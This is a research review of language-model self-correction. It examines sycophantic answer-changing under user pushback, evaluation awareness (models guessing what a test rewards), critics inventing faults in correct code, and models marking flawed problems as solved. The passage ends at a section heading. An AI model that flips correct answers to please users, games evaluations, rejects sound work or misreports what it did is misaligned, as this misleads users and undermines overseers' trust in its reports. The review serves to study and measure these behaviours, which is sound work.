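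In most self-correction experiments, researchers send the same review request after every answer. The request is as likely to follow a right answer as a wrong one, so a model that was 80% confident in its answer should stay 80% confident. If researchers instead use oracle labels to send the request only after wrong answers, the request proves that there is an error. The wording is the same in both experiments, and the model usually cannot tell which one it is in. Some willingness to change its answer may therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty about why the user is asking.

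There is some evidence that models can reason this way about other people's claims. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) found that, in controlled tests, models took account of a speaker's motives much as a rational listener would. But we also need to know whether models revise their answers by the right amount.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by giving models advice of known strength. In the main experiment, they asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then either gave it no advice or told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same option or the other one. The other model did not exist, but its stated accuracy let the researchers calculate how much Gemma's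 confidence should change under Bayes' rule. They also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer or only "xx" in its place.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much as it should have, so the model was overreacting specifically to disagreement.

The confidence levels at which Gemma switched show how much it overreacted. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

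| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50% accuracy on these questions, no better than a coin toss, when its own confidence was below 77%. It would have changed some of these answers anyway, because it sometimes changed a hidden answer without advice.

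Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. Opposing advice made Gemma change 85% of its hidden answers but only 39% of its visible ones. When its answer was visible and it received no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. In a simple test of which number was even, Gemma abandoned about three-quarters of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted as its own, so it was not just copying what it saw.

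Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern. They would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, and they see no reason why showing such a model its own answer should make it stubborn. This is a good argument against a simple urge to agree with everybody, but a weaker one against sycophancy toward users, because the advice came from another model and not from the person Gemma was talking to.

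A self-correction experiment normally leaves the first answer in view, so it may combine two opposing biases. Seeing the answer makes the model more likely to keep it, while a hint of an error makes the model more likely to change it. If a model keeps nearly everything after a carefully neutral request, it may be biased toward its earlier answer, so we can't assume it checked the answer and found it sound.

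### Learning to give way

The overreaction to disagreement may come from post-training, the stage in which developers train a base model, which only continues text, to behave as an assistant. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. If people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

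*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports that sycophancy increases during this training, and that the reward model, a program that stands in for the human raters, often rewards it. Training may also increase sycophancy without directly rewarding agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

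A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the right answers into five groups by how strongly the model had favoured them over a wrong option.

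The three base models that kept answering in the required format abandoned no more than 20% of the right answers in any group, with few exceptions, and almost none of the answers they held most firmly. The post-trained versions abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Every post-trained version abandoned answers more often than its base model, even among answers held equally firmly.

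This is good evidence that post-training causes the behaviour, but rewards for pleasing people can't be the whole cause. One of the families, Tülu 3, gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour some responses over others, and it reduced the problem. In another family, OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. A model could plausibly learn to give way from examples in which an assistant apologises and corrects itself, without any reward for agreement.

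Yao and colleagues also replied to correct answers with "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option. Post-trained models switched to the named option 61% to 100% of the time, but followed the same sentence only 12% to 52% of the time when it came before the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers after the reply. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up confident answers less often than doubtful ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct came closer to that pattern, switching on nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones.

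These results are hard to explain as Bayesian reasoning, even an exaggerated form of it. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, however, models were less likely to change answers they were highly confident in. Perhaps a model weighs the evidence when a third party gives advice with a stated accuracy, but tends to agree when the user objects. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the source of the objection may not explain the difference.

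Some of the sensitivity to hints is present before post-training. When a claim came before the question, even base models gave it more weight if it was attributed to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. But they also responded to "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer. Across the models, that sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Merely mentioning a wrong answer can therefore influence a model. That influence can't explain the effect of "find problems", which names no alternative.

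The main models in this study had 7 to 8 billion parameters and replied with a single letter. Larger models that reason before replying may behave differently.

### Certainty, questions and commands

If models have learned to go along with users, a confident user should influence them more than a hesitant one. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, each written in 11 ways. For example, they could ask whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, state that it is, or say "I believe" or "I am convinced" that it is. Other versions reversed the claim or attributed it to "the user".

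The researchers collected ten responses to each version from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models scored the responses from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement. Questions scored close to zero, and the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the other forms, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions. "I believe" produced somewhat more sycophancy than "the user believes".

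The large gap between questions and statements is partly due to the scoring, since a response can hardly agree too much with a user who has expressed no view. The smaller differences between statements, beliefs and convictions are more informative because the user takes a side in all three. None of the topics had a clear right answer, and the models had not already given an answer, so the study shows how models respond to opinions, not how often they abandon correct answers.

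Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoided the problem of scoring agreement by comparing opposite hints. They added a suggestion to each question that nudged the model towards one answer or away from it, and measured how often it gave that answer in each case:

S = log₁₀ (share giving the answer when nudged towards it / share giving it when nudged away)

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 0 means the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it.

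They tested six models on moral judgements, contested public questions and choices between two written answers. Suggestions worded with more certainty, such as "I'm certain" rather than "I think maybe", generally produced higher scores. Commands had the strongest and most consistent effect of any grammatical form. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two written answers, its score for commands rose from 0.28 (a ratio of about 2) at low certainty to 1.83 (a ratio of nearly 70) at high certainty. Its score for suggestions phrased as questions stayed close to zero at every level of certainty.

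"Find problems with your answer" is also a command, so this result suggests that its imperative form may add to the effect of presupposing that the answer has problems. But the model may just be following an instruction, and the comparison can't separate that from deference to the user's opinion.

The pressure can also backfire. On contested questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average score of −0.35 at high certainty, meaning it said "yes" less than half as often when nudged towards "yes" as when nudged away from it.

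In both studies, dealing with the user's assumption worked better than telling the model to resist it. Dubois and colleagues found that having a model rewrite a statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than asking it not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić found that a similar instruction made some models worse, while having a model consider what it would say under the opposite assumption brought most scores close to zero. These results fit the idea that models accept an assumption by default but can set it aside once it is explicit. However, Bhalla and Gligorić's more successful method also gave models ten worked examples and room to reason, which may account for some of the improvement.

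### Is "demand characteristics" the right term for a machine?

Orne's participants guessed what the experimenter hoped to find and tried to help. A model told to "find problems with your answer" doesn't need to guess, because the instruction is explicit. Some of the dispute over the term "demand characteristics" is therefore about whether a model ever acts on a guess about an experiment's purpose.

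Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, looked for this by running classic psychology experiments on language models, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. One was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant compares the lengths of lines after several other people have all given the same obviously wrong answer. Bose gave the models a transcript of scripted wrong answers. The "named" prompt identified the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, while the "blind" prompt described a routine group task.

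The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, a model with public weights from OpenAI, alongside approximate human figures.

| Experiment | Measure | Humans | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Share of answers that follow the group's mistake | 37% | 0% | 83% |
| Framing | Extra preference for a safe option when the prompt describes gains, not losses | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points |
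| Anchoring, known facts | Pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | Same | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | Extra willingness to continue a failing project after investing in it | 35 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The conformity result looks a lot like the behaviour of Orne's helpful participants. In its conforming replies, the model stated the correct answer about the lines and then gave the group's answer instead. It conformed only when the description identified the experiment. Two Llama models, however, hardly ever conformed under either description.

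Bose cautions that the name may have worked as an instruction to act out the famous result. Using a false label, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, would help to settle this, but Bose has not yet tried it. Naming the sunk cost experiment did not produce its textbook result, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

The LessWrong essay *Demand Characteristics* makes a broader case for the term, arguing that models learn about evaluations from the text they train on and that reinforcement learning then rewards them for guessing which behavior an evaluation will score well. It cites an experimental model studied by Apollo Research and OpenAI, whose written reasoning included guesses such as "the scoring may reward decision to decline". The share of runs with explicit reasoning about the evaluation rose from 2.0% early in reinforcement learning to 20.6%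 later on.

The essay also considers the objection that this is just sophisticated instruction-following or sycophancy. It proposes experiments in which the scoring rule conflicts with the task. If a model satisfied the rule at the expense of the task, it would be responding to its idea of the evaluation, not just doing what the user asked.

The sceptic's explanation of self-correction is simpler. Yao and colleagues' models changed their answers when challenged, but they replied with a single letter and no written reasoning about the purpose of a study. Any doubtful user might type the same challenge, so the models did not need to recognise an experiment.

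The term "demand characteristics" is still useful if it refers to the cues and leaves open what happens inside the model. Corneille and Lush distinguish these cues from demand effects, which are the effects the cues have on behavior. A researcher can find the cues by reading the prompt and measure their effects by changing the wording, without assuming that the model has motives or understands the study.

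Remedies from psychology may not all work on a model, though. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) simulated customers who, like most human participants, did not know the experimental design. They found that changing the treatment also changed details that the prompt had left unspecified and that should have stayed constant. Similarly, a harsher review request might make a model assume that the question is harder or that the user is an expert. Comparing two requests would then show the total effect of the wording, but not how much of it came from the presupposition.

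Whether a model accommodates a presupposition, overreacts to weak evidence or obeys an instruction, it can change an answer without having found anything wrong with it. These explanations make different predictions, however. If a researcher truthfully tells the model that every answer gets the same review request, the request is no longer evidence of an error. A model that had been inferring an error from the request should then change fewer answers. A model that had simply learned to comply would probably change about as many as before.

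## Do models invent faults when told to find them?

In some experiments, the model writes a critique but no second answer, and researchers score the critique, often by counting the real faults it names. They don't have to work out why an answer changed, but they still can't be sure the model found anything, because a model told to find faults may list some whether or not it has noticed any.

Test sets that contain only flawed work have the same weakness here as in tests of revision, because a critic that finds fault with everything gets a perfect score. Requiring critics to name the specific fault only partly solves this, since a critic that lists ten possible faults will often include the real one. Researchers also have to count how often critics report faults in sound work, to separate skill at finding faults from compliance with the instruction to find them.

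Some tests still leave out correct solutions. *RealCritic* (2025), which scores critiques by the corrections they lead to, includes a set of only incorrect solutions and presents it as a clean measure of how well models identify and fix errors. Its main test is safer because half of the solutions are correct.

### Telling a judge what to look for

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how the wording of a request affects both kinds of result. They took sound step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and planted one error in some of them: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Then they had a model judge the explanations under three prompts.

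| Judge's prompt | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Which of these three errors, if any, is present? (with definitions) | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Check whether a necessary premise is missing | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When the prompt defined the errors, the judge caught more than twice the share of omissions and raised no additional false alarms, so it became better at the task (d′ for omissions rose from about 0.35 to 1.65). When the prompt targeted omissions, the judge caught another 11% of them, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations and missed more of the other errors. A researcher who tested only explanations with omissions would have chosen that prompt as the best.

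If 10 of every 100 explanations had an omission and the rest were sound, the judge given definitions would flag about eight flawed explanations and 18 sound ones. The judge told to look for omissions would flag nine flawed ones and 45 sound ones.

The prompt with definitions had an advantage, though. Park and colleagues had already used a model and the same three categories to screen the sound explanations and confirm the planted errors, which probably removed some cases that this prompt would have got wrong. It is also hard to tell a sound explanation from one with an omission, since every explanation leaves something out. The two people who checked the sound explanations disagreed mostly about borderline omissions, so some of the 50% may be fair criticism.

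People who answered the general question about errors did about as well as the model, flagging 15.5% of sound explanations and catching 39% of omissions. They flagged 4% of sound explanations when the final moral verdict matched the benchmark's and 27% when it did not. Some seem to have reported an error in the reasoning because they disliked the conclusion.

### Early critics and the missing control

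In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries, hoping to help people judge work that is hard to check. In the training examples, every critique followed a judgement that the summary had a flaw. They acknowledged that they "force" the model to criticise even a perfect answer, and they trained it to give a separate score for whether there was anything to criticise.

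People found fault with 78% of the model's summaries when they had eight model-written critiques to draw on, up from 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They may have noticed more real flaws or come to believe in imaginary ones. To check, Saunders and colleagues used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, so the critiques did reveal some real flaws.

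The writers also judged the other criticisms, and considered 71% valid when readers had help and 73% when they did not. But readers with help made more criticisms in total, which works out to about 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without. This check cannot measure the false-alarm rate for good summaries because all of these summaries were deliberately misleading.

Some later prompts let the model report no faults. The one used in *DeepCritic* (2025), for example, asks for the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or −1 if every step is correct.

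In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code by training CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, mostly on programs in which contractors had hidden bugs. It caught more hidden bugs than contractors who were paid to review code. But critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug. They built a search procedure that could favour longer or shorter critiques to adjust the balance between missed and invented bugs, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

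CriticGPT's two main test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so they show how often it invented faults alongside real ones, but not how often it found fault with a correct program. Two smaller tests come closer to this. In one, the critic examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In the other 76%, the complaint was either minor or wrong. In a separate group without critiques, second reviewers gave only 6% of the "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating. The critic clearly found some real problems, but the comparison favours it, because the 24% includes only answers it had flagged and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

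The other small test used pairs of programs written for difficult programming competitions. Contractors had to say which program in each pair had passed its tests and which had failed. Critiques of both programs did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for an early version of the critic to spot. Even so, a critic that does well on programs known to have bugs may be of little use to someone who doesn't know which program has one.

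Later that year, *CriticAL* (2024) measured hits and false alarms for a model that criticised statistical models and had to support each criticism with a statistic. A simpler critic without this requirement invented faults, and the revisions that followed added irrelevant variables.

### Harmful replies and overstated critiques

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-critique to train a less harmful assistant at Anthropic. After the model replied to a user, they told it to "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", or unethical, racist, dangerous and so on, and then to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The first request is a presupposing prompt, but the replies usually were harmful, because the user messages came from people trying to bait the model, or from a model imitating them, and the assistant's earlier training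 had rewarded only helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique first. Small models produced less harmful rewrites when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original replies. A better rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the critique before it was correct.

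This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the presupposition, because a request to remove harmful content also implies that there is some. We also can't tell from the harmlessness score what happens when a reply was fine to begin with. Helpfulness scores fell as the revisions continued. Some of that drop was intended, since an assistant that won't explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi is less helpful to the person asking, but needless changes to harmless replies could also lower the score.

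### Correct programs, rejected

False alarms are easier to measure in code, where tests show whether a program works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows the results for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

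| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
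| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

For GPT-4o, the longest prompt caught four more buggy programs than the shortest and rejected 77 more correct ones.

The longest prompt never states that the program is wrong, but two of its three steps describe what to do about a fault. It asks for the verdict first, so writing the explanation can't influence the verdict, but the model reads all three steps before it answers. Four of the five models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for a fix than when it asked only for an explanation, as we would expect if the request for a fix acts as a hint that the program is wrong.

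However, a hint can't explain all of GPT-4o's increase. Most of it came from the request for an explanation, which Jin and Chen worded neutrally, asking why the program did or did not meet the description.

In 48% of 4,190 rejections of correct programs, the model claimed broadly that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a task requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a short task description may not specify how the program should behave in unusual cases.

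The models in this study judged programs they had not written, so the false-alarm rates may not carry over to self-critique. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) found that weaker models using software tools also tended to mistake a correct earlier step for an error.

### When real faults are rare

Even a modest false-alarm rate can produce mostly false reports. Suppose ten of the 1,000 functions in a program have a security hole, and a critic catches nine of them but also flags 20% of the sound functions. It will file 207 reports, and about 4% of them will be right.

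*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how such reports have affected volunteer software projects. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had paid for reports of security holes. They closed the scheme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how much sound code the models examined without reporting a fault. People hoping for a reward may also submit reports they doubt.

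In the same project, more than 80 AI agents endorsed a claim that OpenSSL, a common encryption library, had a particular security hole. Some of the agents were assigned to attack the claim, but none of them rejected it. A single practical test then showed that the hole did not exist. Telling a model to find fault therefore doesn't guarantee that it will object, even when the claim is false.

### Flaws that models notice but do not report

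Models can also report too few faults. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that checked each step of its own reasoning marked only 11% of steps as wrong when about 20% were. A request that makes such a model more likely to report errors could improve its critiques.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found something similar in much newer models. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other contained a detail that made it impossible, such as a gauge showing that the end of a beam had moved down when the forces on it would lift it. Models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and were not warned that anything might be wrong.

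Most of the 14 models rarely rejected a sound problem. Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times between them. In all 12 replies the model mentioned the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as solved.

Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. They did not tell it to look for a defect.

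| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Sound problems rejected | Sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 2 | 24 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 1 → 0 | 29 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 0 → 2 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Opus 5 and GPT-4o both caught more flaws when the prompt asked them to describe a fault. Opus 5 raised no false alarms, but GPT-4o rejected nearly three times as many correct programs as it did without that request. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that newer models are generally less prone to invent faults, but they show that asking for faults can help a model detect real ones as well as lead it to report faults simply because it was asked.

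The size of Opus 5's improvement is uncertain because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs with the original wording. Three of the models also solved fewer sound problems with the new wording, a drawback that false alarms don't measure. In a smaller test with nine pairs, Yang and Wang combined the new wording with an instruction to check for flaws, and five models rejected more sound problems than before.

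*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models can get better at detecting errors without raising many more false alarms. Strengthening a pattern of internal activity linked to critique raised error detection by 5% on one test, and only a few models became slightly worse at recognising sound reasoning.

### "Could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, argues that models hold useful doubts about their answers but express them only when asked. He put the question "Could you be wrong?" to ChatGPT after each of three flawed answers:

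- The model had paired "home" and "family" with Sara and "career" and "office" with John. When asked, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- It had answered a medical question about an invented disease. When asked, it pointed out that the disease seemed to be fictional.
- It had described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or less happily when they have many options. When asked, it added that some studies had failed to find a strong effect.

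Hills repeated each conversation more than ten times with similar results, and saw comparable behaviour in three other models. The model must have had some of this knowledge already, because the question contains no information about diseases or psychology experiments. He also made up his own disease, in case the model had read about the first one, and the model recognised that as fictional too.

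But that doesn't show that the model knew its answers were flawed, because Hills asked the question after three flawed answers and no sound ones. Every reply he prints begins with "Yes", which is reasonable whatever the answer, since almost any answer could be wrong. If the model would also have said yes and listed several doubts about a sound answer, its doubts would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

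Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. In one case, the model's criticisms eventually included the bias that researchers had found in its moral judgements, "along with many others". As with CriticGPT, a longer list is more likely to include the real fault, and Hills does not report how many of the other criticisms were valid.

The research on people that inspired the prompt had a better control. In a study Hills cites, Herzog and Hertwig asked people to consider how their first answer to a factual question might be wrong and then to answer again. A control group simply gave a second answer. Averaging the two answers helped much more for the people who had considered how they might be wrong. A similar comparison for models would need both sound and flawed answers, and someone would have to check whether each doubt was justified.

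## Which published self-correction gains are in doubt?

In 2023, three teams reported several of the best-known gains from having a model criticise its own answers. Critics have since attributed most of those gains to experimental design. A review request that hints at an error is only one possible cause, so every result needs the same checks: how the request was worded, which answers the model reviewed, whether the researchers counted correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, and what control they used.

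### Gains that vanish without the answer key

The request to "find problems with your answer" comes from Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, designed this method mainly to help a model operate a computer, but they also tried it on eight sets of arithmetic and commonsense questions. They told GPT-3.5, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and then, "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." The model could go through these two steps up to twice.

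In the main results, RCI raised the percentage of correct answers on all eight datasets. But Kim and colleagues used oracle labels to stop revision as soon as an answer was correct, so the model never reviewed a correct first answer. An appendix gives the results without these labels.

| Question set | First answer | RCI with labels | RCI without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
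| MultiArith | 94.5 | 97.6 | 86.6 |
| AddSub | 88.6 | 89.8 | 83.1 |
| SVAMP | 80.7 | 84.6 | 79.1 |
| SingleEq | 86.6 | 94.5 | 83.1 |
| AQuA | 60.2 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6 | 68.1 | 46.1 |
| StrategyQA | 48.8 | 61.8 | 48.8 |

Without labels, the model lost accuracy on seven of the eight sets. The exception was StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions. The model's first answers to them were no better than chance. About half were wrong, so even random changes would have left its score about the same.

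The scores are all consistent with samples of 254 questions. If that was the sample size, the CommonSenseQA gain with labels came from correcting nine of 90 wrong answers. Making two different random guesses per question among the other four options would have corrected about 45. Without labels to prevent changes to its 164 right answers, the model changed at least 47 of them to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a later version of GPT-3.5 and found the same reversal, including the fall to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA. The changes were much smaller on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, where the score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with labels and fell to 75.1% without them.

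Some of the conversations they print look like compliance with the hint. In one, GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that three cities had 260 sheep in total. When asked to find problems with its answer, it began, "I apologize for the mistake in my previous response," then repeated the same calculation and concluded that there were no problems. In another, the model was asked what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword, and it correctly chose a puncture wound. On review, it objected that swords in fencing matches are usually blunt, although the question had specified a sharp one, and switched its answer to "competition".

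The labels therefore explain RCI's gain, and the hint may explain part of the loss that appeared without them.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) openly told their model whether its answers were correct. The model answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program checked whether the answer exactly matched the correct one. If it did not, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again with its reflections in view, until it had failed three times in a row. In a version where the model was also given the relevant passages, it answered 61% of the questions correctly at first, and Reflexion added 14 percentage points.

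The model received a failure signal only when it had failed, so the signal was accurate feedback rather than a misleading cue. The study also had better controls than RCI. When the model retried the failed questions without any added help, it solved none of them. A stronger control let it see its most recent attempt, and adding the written reflection improved on that by eight points. This is fair evidence that reflection helps a model that has been correctly told it failed, although eight points is only eight questions. Exact matching also rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, so some of the corrections may have changed only the wording.

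The experiment could not show whether the model can detect its own errors. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking the same 100 questions without the passages. With labels marking whether its answers were correct, GPT-4 rose from 49 right answers to 59. Without the labels, it had 49 right after one round of review and 43 after two.

These objections don't apply to another of Shinn and colleagues' results. In AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer, the model reflected when it kept repeating an action or had taken more than 30 actions. The control restarted in the same situations without reflecting. With reflection, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, about 22 percentage points more than without it. The game signals when a task is complete, so this is assisted correction. Neither a hint nor a lack of second attempts explains the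 difference.

### When the review explains the task better than the question did

The main results in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) did not use labels. Models wrote feedback on their own work and revised that work up to four times, on seven tasks ranging from mathematics to dialogue. Worked examples in the prompts showed the models what good feedback looked like. The feedback had to be "actionable", meaning that it should contain a concrete step likely to improve the output. This requirement assumes that the output needs improving, which is reasonable for a dull reply or a slow program but not for a correct answer to a math problem.

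In mathematics the assumption had little effect. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and no model gained more than 0.2 points. About a quarter of ChatGPT's first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its mistakes, even if it objected only to wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. The model approved its own work too often, which is the opposite of what a strong hint would produce.

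Self-Refine's largest gain on an automatically scored task came from writing sentences that used up to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The feedback prompt made this requirement clearer. It included the question "what concepts from the concept list are missing from the sentence?", which also presupposes that some are missing. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt beat Self-Refine's original result, and self-correction then lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

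The weak first prompt is therefore the main explanation for the original gain. The presupposing question may have caused the later fall, since more of the texts now had nothing missing. But a model can also drop words by accident when it rewrites a long paragraph.

Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in other Self-Refine tasks. Some of the prompts for the first reply had instructions or examples that did not match the task, including mislabeled examples, while the review prompts had suitable ones. They raise a related objection to the harmlessness revisions in *Constitutional AI*, because the prompt for the first reply did not ask the model to avoid harmful content.

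Self-Refine's headline gain of about 20 points also averages different kinds of score. For dialogue, judges compared first drafts with refined ones, and GPT-4 scored 25.4% for the first drafts and 74.6% for the refined ones. These scores add up to 100% because they are the shares of comparisons that each version won. The judges clearly preferred the refined replies, but a 49-point margin in preference is not equivalent to a 49-point gain in accuracy.

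Madaan and colleagues ran a control that bears on demand. They replaced the specific feedback with a generic instruction such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", which implies a shortcoming without identifying one. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% after revising with no feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. More than half of this 3.6-point gain therefore did not depend on identifying a fault. Generic feedback also did nearly as well as specific feedback for inventing acronyms (54.0 against 56.4). Specific feedback mattered much more for rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, where the scores were 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

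*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) has the same weakness as the concept task. Okumura gave four recent models six business scenarios in which a correlation did not justify a causal claim. In one, firms that adopted AI had lower labour costs, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. When asked for practical advice, the models named a specific reason for doubt, such as a confounding factor, in only 7% to 18% of responses. Okumura then wrote, in Japanese, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Of the responses that had lacked caution, 71% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 100% (GPT 5.5) showed it after this prompt.

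The request specifies what kind of objection the model should look for, although it does not presuppose an error. It also closely resembles the first prompt in a separate "academic" condition, which asked models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In that condition, 92% to 100% of first responses were cautious. The recovery may therefore show only that models discuss causation when someone asks them to, whether in the first message or the second. It still supports Okumura's conclusion that the models had not lost the ability to be cautious, but it is weak evidence that they had noticed a mistake.

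The study also could not detect false alarms, because caution was the right response in all six scenarios. A model that answered every causal question by naming possible confounding factors would have scored 100%. A fair test would include some scenarios with good causal evidence, such as a randomised trial, to see whether the same request produces unwarranted caution in those cases.

Okumura acknowledges that the recovery rate lacks a control. The models' earlier advice was still in context when the request was made, so the effect of the request cannot be separated from the effect of the conversation. The proposed control would put the business question and the causal instruction together in a new conversation. Okumura also notes that a weaker request, such as "please think about it again", remains untested. The experiment is also smaller than it looks, because each model's 60 responses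 came from ten runs of the same six scenarios.

### Letting the model mark its own revisions

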